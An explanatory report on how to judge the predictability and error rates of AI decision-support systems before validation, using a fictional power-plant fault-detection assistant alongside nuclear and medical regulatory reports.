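# Predictability and Error Rates of AI Decision-Support Systems Before Validation

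## Decision-support systems and their two kinds of error

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person an alert, a ranking or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. "AI assistant" is a looser name for this. Hospitals use such systems to identify patients who may be getting worse, pharmacies use them to catch dangerous drug combinations, and plant engineers use them to find machines that need repair.

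Decision-support software can raise an alert when nothing is wrong (a false positive, or false alarm) or fail to raise one when something is wrong (a false negative, or miss). Whether the system is safe to use depends on how often each error happens and how well people can anticipate what the software will do. Nobody knows a new system's error rates until someone has tested an unchanging version of it on suitable cases, so anyone who has to judge the system before then must do so without them.

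### Advice and control

What separates decision support from automation is whether anything happens without a person's agreement. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses four levels of autonomy:

- **Information:** the software shows data, and the operator works out what it means.
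- **Advice:** the software suggests something, and the operator has to review the suggestion and actively accept it.
- **Limited control:** the software takes small actions itself, such as moving a single actuator, while an operator watches and can veto.
- **Full autonomy:** the software plans and carries out sequences of actions across several systems, probably with little oversight.

Decision support covers information and advice. Moving from advice to limited control reverses the default, because an automatic action goes ahead if the operator does nothing, while advice is not carried out.

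Adelard treats software that highlights anomalies or predicts when a machine will need maintenance as giving advice. Advice is harder to vouch for than information because operators can usually check a displayed fact against another source, but the range of advice a system might give, and the reasons behind it, are much harder to determine.

American medical law draws a related line for a narrower purpose. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software qualifies. One criterion, described in the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis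 for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendation. This criterion concerns the software's intended purpose and doesn't establish how a hurried clinician will use it. Software that fails the criterion doesn't get the exemption, but it can still be decision support in the ordinary sense, with a person making the decision.

### A fictional plant assistant

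The example from here on is an AI assistant in a power plant. The assistant and all its figures are fictional. It reads records from sensors that measure vibration, temperature, pressure and flow, and it flags equipment that may be developing a fault, such as a worn pump bearing or a sticking valve. Each record holds the readings from one piece of equipment over a fixed period. The assistant gives each record a score between 0 and 1 and alerts the operator if the score is high enough. The operator then decides whether to send a technician, take the machine out of service or leave it alone. The assistant cannot stop a pump or move a valve itself.

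Real proposals come close to this. Adelard's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier report for ONR, describes systems that would detect subtle patterns in plant sensor data and alert operators to the first signs of stress in safety systems. More recently, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency ran an exercise in which regulators, plant licensees and technologists examined a representative AI application for detecting anomalies in real-time operational data. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), they saw significant potential value in the application but concluded that its technical justification was still a challenge.

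### Four outcomes and the rates they give

Scoring the assistant requires knowing which records came from faulty equipment. The accepted method for determining this is called the reference standard. For a pump, it might mean taking the machine apart. Each record then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the equipment was faulty and whether the assistant flagged it. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 records come from faulty equipment, and that the assistant misses 10% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

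| | Fault present | No fault present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 90 true alerts (true positives) | 495 false alarms (false positives) | 585 |
| **No alert** | 10 misses (false negatives) | 9,405 correct silences (true negatives) | 9,415 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Each of the usual rates is one box divided by a total, and using the wrong total causes much confusion.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of faulty records that the assistant flags: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
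- **The false-negative rate**, or miss rate, is the rest of that column: 10 out of 100, or 10%.
- **Specificity** is the share of healthy records that the assistant leaves alone: 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of healthy records that it wrongly flags: 495 out of 9,900, or 5%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that are real: 90 out of 585, or about 15%.

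Machine-learning engineers say "recall" where doctors say "sensitivity", and "precision" where doctors say "positive predictive value". Adelard says precision measures how well a classifier avoids false positives. That is a fair rough guide, but it can mislead someone who confuses precision with specificity. Here, the same 495 false alarms give a specificity of 95% and a precision of 15%.

False alerts are also easier for people in the control room to identify than misses. An operator who follows up all 585 alerts will find out which ones were false. The ten misses are among the 9,415 records that produced no alert, and nothing in the assistant's output distinguishes them from the healthy ones.

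### Base rates

In the example, about 85% of alerts are false, even though the false-positive rate is only 5%. Healthy records outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so false alerts from 5% of the healthy records far outnumber the true alerts. An operator who hears "5% false-positive rate" may well conclude that only one alert in twenty is false.

The quantity behind this is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the condition is really present. It enters the calculation like this:

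positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose the same assistant is used where the base rate of faults is 0.1% instead of 1%. Of 10,000 records, 10 have real faults. The assistant flags nine and misses one. It also flags 5% of the 9,990 healthy records, which is about 500. Under 2% of its roughly 509 alerts are therefore real. For half of all alerts to be real with sensitivity still at 90%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

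The same arithmetic can make a system look better in testing than it is in use. Adelard notes that plant faults and sensor failures typically make up a very small fraction of real operating data, and that it may make sense to over-represent rare, hazardous events in the data behind a model. Test data may also have a different mix of cases from the plant's, with good reason, because a test with only three real faults gives little information about misses. But if half the records in a test set showed faults, about 95% of the plant assistant's alerts would be real, compared with 15% in the plant, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. A positive predictive value is therefore close to meaningless without its base rate.

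The assistant can still be useful at 15%, because an alert raises the chance that a given record came from faulty equipment from 1% to about 15%. Checking 585 machines to find 90 faults may be worthwhile if each check is a two-minute look at a gauge, but impractical if it means shutting down a cooling circuit. Operators may also start to ignore the alerts because most are false, and then miss real faults.

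### Thresholds and the accuracy figure

All these rates apply to one setting of the threshold, the score above which the assistant raises an alert. Adelard described the effect of changing this setting in a 2021 report. When the threshold is close to zero, almost every record triggers an alert, so the system catches nearly all the real faults but also raises many false alarms. As the threshold goes up, the system raises fewer false alarms and catches fewer real faults. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better model or better data can reduce both.

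Suppose the plant assistant behaves as follows on the original 10,000 records, 100 of which are faulty. Accuracy here means the share of all records, faulty and healthy, that the assistant gets right.

| Threshold | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Alerts that are real | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | 1,485 | 6% | 85.1% |
| Middle | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% |
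| High | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% | 98.7% |
| So high that it never alerts | 0 | 100 | 0 | none raised | 99.0% |

Accuracy and the number of missed faults both rise with each row down the table, and an assistant that does nothing is the most accurate. Adelard makes the same point about any phenomenon that occurs in 1% of cases, where answering "no" every time is 99% accurate.

Accuracy is misleading because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and because the more common kind of case dominates it. At the middle setting, the assistant makes 10 misses and 495 false alarms, for a total of 505 errors. An assistant that missed all 100 faults and raised 405 false alarms would have the same accuracy, even though all its alerts would be wrong.

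Somebody has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss, which requires a judgement about consequences that cannot be derived from statistics. Adelard's 2021 report gives cancer scans as a case where avoiding misses matters most, and facial recognition at a secure door as one where a false positive (letting in the wrong person) is the more serious error. For software that inspects images for structural defects, Adelard expects that false alarms may be more acceptable than misses and that larger defects may require higher performance.

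Developers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The area is useful for comparing models, but Adelard points out that it does not correspond to any particular threshold, so an operator cannot use it to work out how many faults the installed system will miss.

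Users can also mistake a score between 0 and 1 for a probability, reading 0.8 as an 80% chance of a fault. Adelard finds little evidence that the confidence values some models attach to their outputs match the probability of being correct, and advises against relying on them in operation.

In some products the customer sets the threshold. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) lists alert thresholds among the elements a user may be able to configure. It recommends that makers describe who may change such settings, whether a setting applies to one patient, one site or a whole hospital network, and how the device performs at each preset operating point. This is sensible, because two hospitals that run the same software at different thresholds have different error rates, so each pair of rates should be reported with its threshold.

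### Two meanings of "validation"

Software developers and safety regulators use the word "validation" for different activities. When developers train a machine-learning model, they commonly set aside some data, the "validation set", to check progress and choose between versions. In its 2021 and 2026 reports, Adelard likewise describes validation data as data that developers use during training and often draw from the training data. Adelard uses "test data" for the independent data used to assess performance afterwards.

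The FDA took its definition of validation from the quality rules for medical devices then in force, which call for objective evidence that a product can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. In its draft guidance, the agency tells makers to avoid calling training and tuning "validation" in their applications. From here on, this report follows the regulator in using "validation" to mean testing a fixed version of the system, on cases it was not built from, to see whether it does its intended job in its intended setting.

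If the plant assistant's developers train forty versions, keep the one with the fewest errors on a validation set of 2,000 records, and then pick the threshold that looks best on the same records, they could truthfully write that the model showed a 3% false-positive rate "in validation". But because they chose the version and threshold using those records, some of the good result is probably luck that will not carry over to new records. A plant manager who reads "validation" in the regulator's sense will wrongly think that someone has tested the finished product for the job. Anyone who sees the word in a supplier's brochure should ask which records the developers used and whether they changed anything after seeing the results.

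### The safety case

Error rates can inform a decision about safety as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Many approvals of safety-critical equipment are based on detailed conformance to standards. Adelard observed in 2021 that standards lagged behind machine learning, and that novel technology was increasingly being assessed with assurance cases, which argue from how the system behaves and what results from using it. A safety case contains claims, which are true-or-false statements about the system; evidence, such as test results and inspection records; and arguments, which are the reasons the evidence supports the claims. For the plant assistant, one claim might be that a developing pump fault will come to the operator's notice before the pump fails. The evidence might be a trial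 in which the assistant flagged 90 of 100 known faults, and records of weekly manual inspections. The argument would have to include reasons to believe that the pumps in the trial resemble those in this plant, and that the inspections would find the ten faults the assistant missed. Without a trial, the inspection records would be the only evidence for the claim.

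## How the predictability of an AI assistant is rated

A supplier with no trial results can still call its assistant "highly predictable", and a plant's engineers may be tempted to count that in its favour. The phrase can mean at least three things:

- **Repeatability:** the assistant gives the same output every time it receives the same input.
- **Output predictability:** a person or another program can tell in advance what the assistant will do with a given record.
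- **Error predictability:** a person or another program can tell in advance which records the assistant will get wrong.

To test repeatability, an engineer runs the same records twice and compares the outputs. To test output predictability, the engineer also needs somebody to guess the outputs beforehand. A plant can do both before it has any error rates, because neither test requires knowing which machines were really faulty. Error predictability can be measured only after somebody has collected cases with known answers, because errors can't be counted without a reference standard.

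### Why one does not imply another

Suppose the plant assistant alerts at any score above 0.5. On Monday it gives a pump's record a score of 0.58 and raises an alert. On Tuesday the bearing is a tenth of a degree cooler, every other reading is the same, and the score is 0.44, so there is no alert. The assistant is perfectly repeatable, because running either record again gives the same score, but an engineer who has looked after the pump for years could not have guessed which record would trigger an alert.

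According to Adelard, an AI model's output is often a poorly behaved function of its inputs, with many edge cases, which makes it hard to interpolate between test cases. Engineers routinely interpolate with ordinary equipment. If a pipe holds at 10 bar and at 20 bar, they assume it will also hold at 15 bar.

An engineer's score for predicting the assistant's output depends on which records are used. The assistant alerted on 585 of the original 10,000 records, so an engineer who always guesses "no alert" would be right about 94% of the time without knowing anything about the assistant. On a set of 100 records that triggered an alert and 100 that didn't, the same strategy would be right 50% of the time. An engineer who gets 112 of those 200 right has shown little ability, if any, to predict the assistant's output.

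Another fictional version contains a random element. It flags each faulty record with a probability of 90% and each healthy one with a probability of 5%. Nobody can predict whether it will flag a particular record, but its error rates are steady as long as these probabilities stay the same and one error doesn't make another more likely. Over 9,900 healthy records, it will raise 495 false alarms on average, with a standard deviation of about 22, so about 95% of batches that size will have between 450 and 540 false alarms. Among 100 faulty records, it will usually miss between 4 and 16.

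The random version has an advantage when it misses a worn bearing, because it has a 90% chance of catching it on the next record. The repeatable version will keep missing the bearing for as long as the readings look the same. Adelard similarly warns that having AI perform a task more often, or sharing the task among many identical AI systems, may bring little benefit if one systematic fault makes every attempt fail.

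Engineers use error rates to describe both repeatable and non-repeatable assistants, for different reasons. Adelard argues that AI failures are in principle systematic, like those of other software, but that treating them as random is more practical because the inputs that cause them are so difficult to characterise. The randomness in a repeatable assistant's "5% false-positive rate" comes from which records happen to arrive.

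An assistant's outputs can be predictable even when its errors are not. An assistant that never alerts is repeatable, and anyone can predict its output. But it is wrong on every faulty record, so predicting its errors would require finding the faults, which is the job the plant bought it to do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes forecasting AI performance as a research field, makes this argument about any classifier that always gives the same label. The distinction matters in practice because engineers often prefer simple models for safety work on the grounds that they are predictable, yet a simple model's errors may not be easier to anticipate, even though its outputs may well be.

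An assistant's mistakes can be predictable even when its outputs are hard to guess. Suppose nearly all its mistakes come in the first hour after a pump starts up. Operators could then disregard it for that hour and use it the rest of the time. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which a system is predicted to perform well enough, and points out that a system with serious weaknesses can still be useful if people know where those weaknesses are.

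### What is forecast, by whom and from what

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* separates the assistant's own task from the task of forecasting its success. Anyone rating an assistant's predictability must first decide what to forecast, such as whether the assistant will be right, whether its advice will be safe, or how long it will take to answer.

They also have to decide who or what makes the forecast. It can be a person, or the assistant itself if it attaches a confidence value to each output. It can also be a separate program, which the paper calls an assessor, that learns to forecast from the assistant's past successes and failures.

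The rating also depends on what information the forecaster has. An assessor may know things that the plant assistant never receives, such as the age of a sensor or whether other software failed on similar records. Forecasting is easier after seeing the assistant's output, but by then the plant has already spent the time and money to run the assistant. Forecasts can cover one record or a whole month of records, and can look a few seconds or several years ahead.

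The formal definition in the paper reflects all this:

unpredictability = the lowest average penalty that any forecaster in a stated group can achieve

The group of forecasters might be "all simple formulas that use one measurement" or "all programs that fit on this computer". A system that looks unpredictable with one forecaster may look predictable with a better one. The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars that each average 62.5% success. One car's success depends mainly on how winding the road is, so a formula with that single input forecasts it well. Forecasting two others requires both windingness and fog, and another two have patterns that simple formulas can't capture. A buyer who saw only the 62.5% average would think all six cars were equally good.

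Predictability therefore depends on the rater as well as the assistant. A vibration specialist and a newly qualified operator could honestly give the same assistant different ratings.

### Scoring a forecast

For yes-or-no results, the paper's example of a penalty is the Brier score. The forecaster states a probability that the assistant will be right about a record. The result counts as 1 if the assistant is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the square of the difference:

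Brier score = average of (forecast probability − result)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers "50%" every time scores 0.25.

Suppose engineers pick 20 difficult records for the plant assistant, ten from steady running and ten from pumps that have just started up. The assistant is right on nine of the steady records and four of the start-up records, or 13 of 20 overall. Three forecasters might have done as follows.

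| Forecaster's method | Steady running | Start-up | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain the assistant is right | 100% | 100% | 0.350 |
| Uses the overall average | 65% | 65% | 0.228 |
| Uses a figure for each condition | 90% | 40% | 0.165 |

In the bottom row, each of the nine correct steady records adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the one wrong record adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 0.90. Four of the start-up records add 0.36 each and the other six add 0.16 each, for a total of 2.40. Dividing the sum of 3.30 by the 20 records gives 0.165.

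A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events it rates as 65% likely happen about 65% of the time. Here, the forecaster that gives one overall average and the forecaster that gives separate figures are both perfectly calibrated. But calibration alone is a weak test, because hearing "65%" every time doesn't help an operator decide when to double-check the assistant.

A forecaster can also get a low Brier score without knowing which records the assistant will get wrong. The assistant made 505 errors on the original 10,000 records, so a forecaster who gave every record a 95% chance of being right would have scored about 0.048, far lower than any figure in the table. A Brier score therefore means little without the score for a constant forecast on the same records.

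Even the best forecaster may still receive some penalty. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster who knows this still gets an average Brier score of 0.21. Similarly, nobody could work out which healthy pump the random version of the plant assistant will flag next, however long they studied it.

### How well forecasters have done

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2022 experiment in which Burnell and colleagues forecast whether AI agents would succeed at navigation tasks in a competition called the AnimalAI Olympics. Forecasts based on all the agents' average success rate had a Brier score of 0.248, hardly better than chance. Using each agent's own average improved the score to 0.176. A program given the agent's identity and three facts about the task (the reward's size, distance and position) scored 0.154. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing which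 agent was attempting the task.

In the same competition, an agent named Sparklemotion was more accurate than one named Juohmaru but much less predictable. The paper suggests plotting accuracy against predictability, and notes that Juohmaru could then be the better choice. Which is better seems to depend on the job. A plant with a second check on every pump could use the more accurate assistant and rely on the check to catch unexpected errors. A plant that relies on operators to know when to distrust the assistant might prefer the more predictable one. Predictability can't be the only goal in either case, because an assistant that always fails is perfectly predictable.

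The paper describes another 2022 experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor to predict when versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, would make mistakes in tidying up data. Rejecting every task that the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. This raised the share of answers that were correct from 55.2% to 69.2%. The models' own confidence values predicted success slightly better than the assessor did, with a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.125 for the largest model, but they were available only after running the model.

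GPT-3 is several generations out of date, and these figures don't carry over to current models. The method is still usable, but training an assessor requires knowing whether the model was right or wrong on many individual tasks, and a plant with an unvalidated assistant doesn't have those results. The assistant's own confidence values are available from the start, but the plant would have to check them against known cases before relying on them.

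The remaining option is to have people predict the errors, and the evidence on how well they do this is mixed. Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that language models tended to do worse on questions that people judged to be harder, so human judgements of difficulty could in principle forecast errors. But people made poor use of this when they tried to spot and reject wrong answers. An engineer's confidence that they would notice a wrong answer therefore needs to be tested like any other forecast.

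### Unexpected and indeterminate behaviour

Adelard's 2026 report has a section on "indeterminate model behaviour", which sounds as if it were about randomness. Yet the same report maintains that AI components will consistently give the same output for the same input. What is indeterminate is people's knowledge of the model. Adelard lists what a justification of the wider system needs to establish about its AI component:

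- what it is supposed to do;
- the range of inputs on which it can run, and the range on which it should be right;
- what it will do with data unlike its training data;
- every output it could possibly produce;
- how its behaviour may change over time.

The plant assistant does well on some of these. Its possible outputs are easy to describe, since it can only produce a score between 0 and 1 and an alert or no alert. If its makers freeze the model, its behaviour changes only when they replace it, although the plant around it may change. Its behaviour on unfamiliar data is much harder to establish. According to Adelard, unexpected behaviour is more likely on inputs that the training data represents poorly, such as those that occur when other components fail. A loose temperature sensor, for example, may send readings that never occurred in training, so the assistant is least predictable when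 something in the plant has gone wrong.

Adelard also separates unexpected behaviour from error. An AI can surprise people because it has failed, because it meets requirements that were vague, or because it is correct in a way that nobody anticipated. For example, a requirement to "flag developing faults" might or might not cover a seal that will last another two years. If the assistant flags a pump and the technician finds nothing, it may have raised a false alarm or detected a fault that the technician can't see yet.

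An operator who logs every surprise as an error will overcount false alarms and undercount misses, which produce no alert. Counting surprises can show that operators don't understand the assistant well, but it doesn't measure the error rate.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the report of a project in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through two possible uses of AI, also describes AI as failing "in less predictable ways than traditional software". It makes a partial exception for narrow machine learning models, which learn one task from labelled examples, because their results are easier to check than those of a general-purpose text generator. The plant assistant is in this group, but a model that is easy to check may still perform badly when tested.

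### When the assistant is a language model

If the plant replaces its score-and-alert assistant with a language model that reads the same sensor records along with technicians' notes and writes its advice in English, identical questions can get different answers. The model builds its answer a small piece of text at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and in common settings the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Engineers can turn the random choice off, but small rounding differences between computer runs can still change which piece is chosen when two are almost equally probable. Answers may also change if a supplier that hosts the model updates it. Adelard's statement about identical outputs holds for a fixed model under controlled conditions, and a plant would have to check that those conditions apply.

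A model that gives the same answer every time to the same input can still answer differently when a question is reworded, for example from "Is pump 4 safe to run tonight?" to "Any reason to stop pump 4 tonight?" Adelard notes that speech-based interfaces are sensitive to nuance and to highly variable inputs. Operators don't phrase a question the same way every time, so variation with wording may matter more to them than variation between identical runs.

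A plant can measure how often an assistant's advice changes when a question is repeated and when it is reworded. It might ask each of 50 maintenance questions ten times in exactly the same words and count the questions for which the recommended action changed at least once. It could then repeat the test with ten different wordings of each question. Differences in the assistant's phrasing should not count, because "stop the pump" and "take the pump out of service" are the same advice.

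Ten identical answers to the same question are weak evidence that a model is predictable. If the model gives different advice in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one change in ten runs is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. It takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The result applies only to the model version, settings and questions tested, so a plant can't rely on a figure measured on another product. Even perfect consistency wouldn't establish accuracy, since a model can recommend the same wrong action in every run.

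### Levels of understanding and of assurance challenge

A different approach is to rate how well people understand the system. In a 2021 report for ONR, Adelard proposed three levels of understanding and suggested that the level a product needs should depend on its autonomy and how critical it is to safety.

At Level 1, the people responsible know how reliable the product is in the setting where they will use it, roughly how it works, and whether it keeps learning while in use. At Level 2, they know in detail what the training data covered, so they can tell when the product is working outside it. They also know in broad terms why it made its decisions. Adelard gives the example of a rover that would be dangerous to use in snow because its training included none. At Level 3, they can go through past and hypothetical decisions in detail, with reasons a person can understand. Adelard considered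 Levels 1 and 2 feasible with 2021 technology and thought Level 3 was probably beyond most commercial products.

A plant can't work through the levels in order with an unvalidated assistant. Level 1 requires knowledge of the product's reliability, which is unknown before validation. Part of Level 2 may be available much sooner, because the supplier can provide a description of the training data on the first day. The plant could then know that the training data included no pump start-ups, but still not know how often the assistant misses a fault in steady running. Recording each item separately would be more informative than giving the plant's understanding a single number.

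The levels describe what people should know, but someone still has to check whether they know it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this for people who decide whether to deploy the most advanced AI systems. The decision-maker writes a statement claiming to understand the system, the argument for its safety and the decision itself, and lists what they don't understand and whether it matters. The claim is then supported or undermined by tests of whether they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. Barrett and colleagues devised such tests but had not yet tried taking them, so we don't know whether a good result would show real understanding. Asking for predictions is still a sound idea, and the guessing exercise with hidden outputs is a simple version of it.

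The 2021 report also combined autonomy and safety criticality into an "assurance challenge level", or ACL, where 4 is the hardest. Adelard labelled the table "illustrative only".

| Safety criticality | Advice to an operator | Advice and supervised action | Full automation for part of a mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | ACL1 | ACL2 | ACL3 |
| **Medium** | ACL2 | ACL3 | ACL4 |
| **High** | ACL3 | ACL4 | ACL4 |

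Adelard's example of highly critical advice, an alarm system that detects possible faults in the reactor core, is at ACL3 in the table. Its example of medium criticality, software that alerts people to possible abnormal behaviour in process vessels, is at ACL2. The plant assistant could belong in either row, depending on what its pumps do. An assistant that watches a reactor cooling pump would face a harder challenge than identical software that watches a pump in the car-park drains. The level therefore reflects how much depends on the assistant and how freely it acts, but not how predictable it is, so a plant would have to rate predictability separately.

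### Published scales

No common scale appears to rate decision-support systems as having high, medium or low predictability. The nearest published scheme is for self-driving vehicles. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which proposes changes to the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, sets out four predictability classes from P0 to P3. For each set of driving conditions, assessors measure predictability on several channels, and the worst channel decides the class. They must declare which kind of observer the class applies to and how they calibrated the measurements. The individual measurements stay in the safety case that supports the class. The thresholds for the classes "are not universal constants", according to the paper.

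A plant could prevent much of the confusion about what "predictable" means by naming the observer and the conditions, as the paper does. It couldn't use the paper's classes directly, because they depend on measurements that the paper offers as evidence for validation, and a plant that has just received an assistant may not have any.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of AI systems that organisations build for themselves, also lets a single high score override the average. Its example of a decision-support system, a question-and-answer agent, averaged 1.42 across all categories, below the 1.5 that separates low risk from medium. But the agent scored 3 for the sensitivity of its data, and that score alone put it in the high-risk tier. The same rule would suit predictability. An assistant that is easy to anticipate in steady running but very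 hard to anticipate during start-up should get the start-up rating, not an overall "medium".

ONR's example criteria for judging AI applications in nuclear installations do not list predictability separately, though an assessor would have to consider it to say anything about failure modes. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) reports that Adelard developed mock safety, security and environment cases for a pilot project on AI in nuclear plants. For its next project, ONR planned further outlines of mock safety cases and a qualitative framework for judging whether an AI application was ready for regulators. The funding proposal, *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), gives these examples of criteria: an understanding of the application's failure modes and their consequences, independent safeguards, experience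 from other industries or from demonstrations, and clear roles for people and AI.

Without a common scale, a plant has to write its own criteria and choose who applies them. The supplier knows the model best but also wants to sell it. In its 2026 report, the regulator ONR expects nuclear operators to have enough expertise to assess the AI they buy and understand how it can fail. Operators remain legally accountable even if they hand some governance work to suppliers. This suggests that the supplier should provide the information and the plant should assign the rating, preferably with the help of someone who will use the assistant.

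### What a rating can do before validation

A rating of "high", "medium" or "low" given before validation is a judgement about the assistant's design and its task. It can't be converted into an error rate, because the same design can have very different error rates. The plant assistant missed 2, 10 or 30 of 100 faults depending on whether its threshold was low, middle or high. An assessor who had looked at the model, its training data and its task would have given it the same predictability rating at all three thresholds.

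The rating is also ordinal, so it ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are. "Medium" is worse than "high", but not by a known amount. Giving the ratings numbers such as 3, 2 and 1 doesn't change this. If a plant multiplied one of these numbers by the failure rate of its pumps, the result would be meaningless.

Researchers could in principle build a table that converts ratings to error rates, using many assistants that assessors had rated before testing and whose error rates later became known. If 40 assistants rated "high" had miss rates between 1% and 25%, the next assistant rated "high" would probably fall in that range too. The range would be a reasonable starting guess for planning a trial, but far too vague to support a claim about a particular cooling pump.

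Before a plant has error rates for an assistant, it still has to decide how to test it and how closely to supervise it at first. A rating can help if it comes with its reasons. If the assistant's outputs aren't repeatable, testers should run each case several times. If tiny changes in a record can flip its output, they should test clusters of similar records as well as widely spaced ones. If it is likely to see conditions that were missing from its training data, the trial should include those conditions, or the plant should forbid using the assistant in them. ONR similarly says that extra protective measures may be appropriate for AI in general during commissioning and early operation, until people understand the risks better.

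The main danger is that people will read "high predictability" as "few mistakes". A plainer name, such as "expected testing effort", would reduce that risk. So would a rule that the rating can be used to add tests or supervision but never to remove them. Under that rule, mistakenly rating a system "low" would create some unnecessary work for the plant, but a system mistakenly rated "high" would still get the same tests and weekly inspections as an unrated one.

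## Why error rates are unknown before validation

If a supplier cannot tell a plant manager the assistant's miss rate, it may be because nobody has measured it, in which case test data can provide the figure. It may also be that nobody has defined exactly what the rate should measure, which has to be settled before test data can be used to calculate it.

### Undefined and unmeasured rates

An assistant has a definite false-positive rate and miss rate only once somebody has fixed:

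- **the version** of the model;
- **the threshold** at which it raises an alert;
- **the condition** it should detect, such as any bearing wear or only wear that needs a repair;
- **the population** of cases, such as every pump on the site or only the cooling pumps in steady running;
- **the time window**, meaning how long before a failure an alert still counts as correct.

Early in development, the data and the model are still changing. Adelard notes that AI developers repeatedly modify both, and that each change affects the model's behaviour on all inputs, including those it already handled well. If the plant assistant's developers add twenty examples of sticking valves to version 12's training data, version 13 may also treat worn bearings differently, so version 12's miss rate can't be assumed to hold for version 13.

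The time window matters more than people usually expect. Suppose the assistant raises 200 alerts on 10,000 pump records, and the plant waits to see which pumps fail.

| A record counts as faulty if the pump fails within | Faulty records | Faulty records flagged | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 40 | 36 | 10% | 1.6% |
| 180 days | 160 | 80 | 50% | 1.2% |

The assistant and its alerts are the same in both rows. The error rate also depends on the unit of counting. If a pump produces 20 daily records before it fails and the assistant flags only the last five, it has missed 75% of the faulty records but caught the fault.

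Hospitals have had this problem with software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model. The area under its ROC curve was 0.62 when the testers used all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they used only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. For an updated version, a similar cut-off lowered the range only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. The drop in the early version shows that a performance figure is incomplete without the time window it covers. It doesn't show exactly how much the software's performance depended on the clinicians because, as Yang and colleagues caution, changing the window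 also changes the mix of patients.

Once all five items are fixed, the error rate has a definite value, even before anyone measures it. To find it, testers have to run that version of the system on cases with known answers.

### Why the design does not give the answer

Engineers can predict much of what ordinary software will do without a trial. If a program sounds an alarm whenever pressure stays above 80 bar for three seconds, an engineer can read the code and say what it will do at any pressure. Conventional assurance builds on this. It starts from a complete specification of what the system should do for every input, traces each requirement through the design into the code, and uses reviews and tests to find where the code departs from the specification.

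Adelard argues that a trained model lacks a complete specification. Plants use AI for tasks that need something like human judgement, and nobody can write down the right response to every possible input. If developers could, they could probably program the task directly without AI. Instead, they write a broad requirement, such as "detect developing pump faults", and collect training examples meant to express it. These examples determine the model's behaviour, but they may not match what the designers meant.

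*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reaches the same conclusion. Training data acts as the specification, and it will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Engineers have to assume that the model is "smooth" in the gaps, so that a record between two training examples gets a response between theirs. Some machine-learning methods don't behave this way, as in the small example of the pump whose alert disappeared when its bearing cooled by a tenth of a degree.

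A model can also learn a pattern its designers never intended it to use. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Reviewers could have checked its code and training procedure and found nothing wrong. The plant assistant might similarly learn to associate an extra temperature sensor with a faulty pump, because technicians tend to fit one when they suspect a problem.

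Researchers can prove mathematically that some models keep the same output when an input changes by less than a set amount. But according to the National Academies, these proofs cover narrow kinds of change and don't scale to large neural networks, so testing is the only way to estimate error rates.

A learning curve, which plots a model's accuracy against the amount of training data, is the closest developers can get to predicting accuracy from a system's design. These curves often follow regular patterns, so developers can extend them to estimate how much more data they need to reach a target accuracy. However, every point on the curve comes from testing the model on cases with known answers, so a supplier without such cases can't draw the curve.

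Even a complete understanding of the model would not give engineers its error rate, because the error rate depends on how often the software's outputs match the facts, and the design determines only the outputs. The pressure alarm's code is transparent, but its rate of false alarms for leaks depends on how often pressure passes 80 bar for harmless reasons. An engineer with full knowledge of the plant assistant could calculate its score for any record and still not know whether the bearing was worn.

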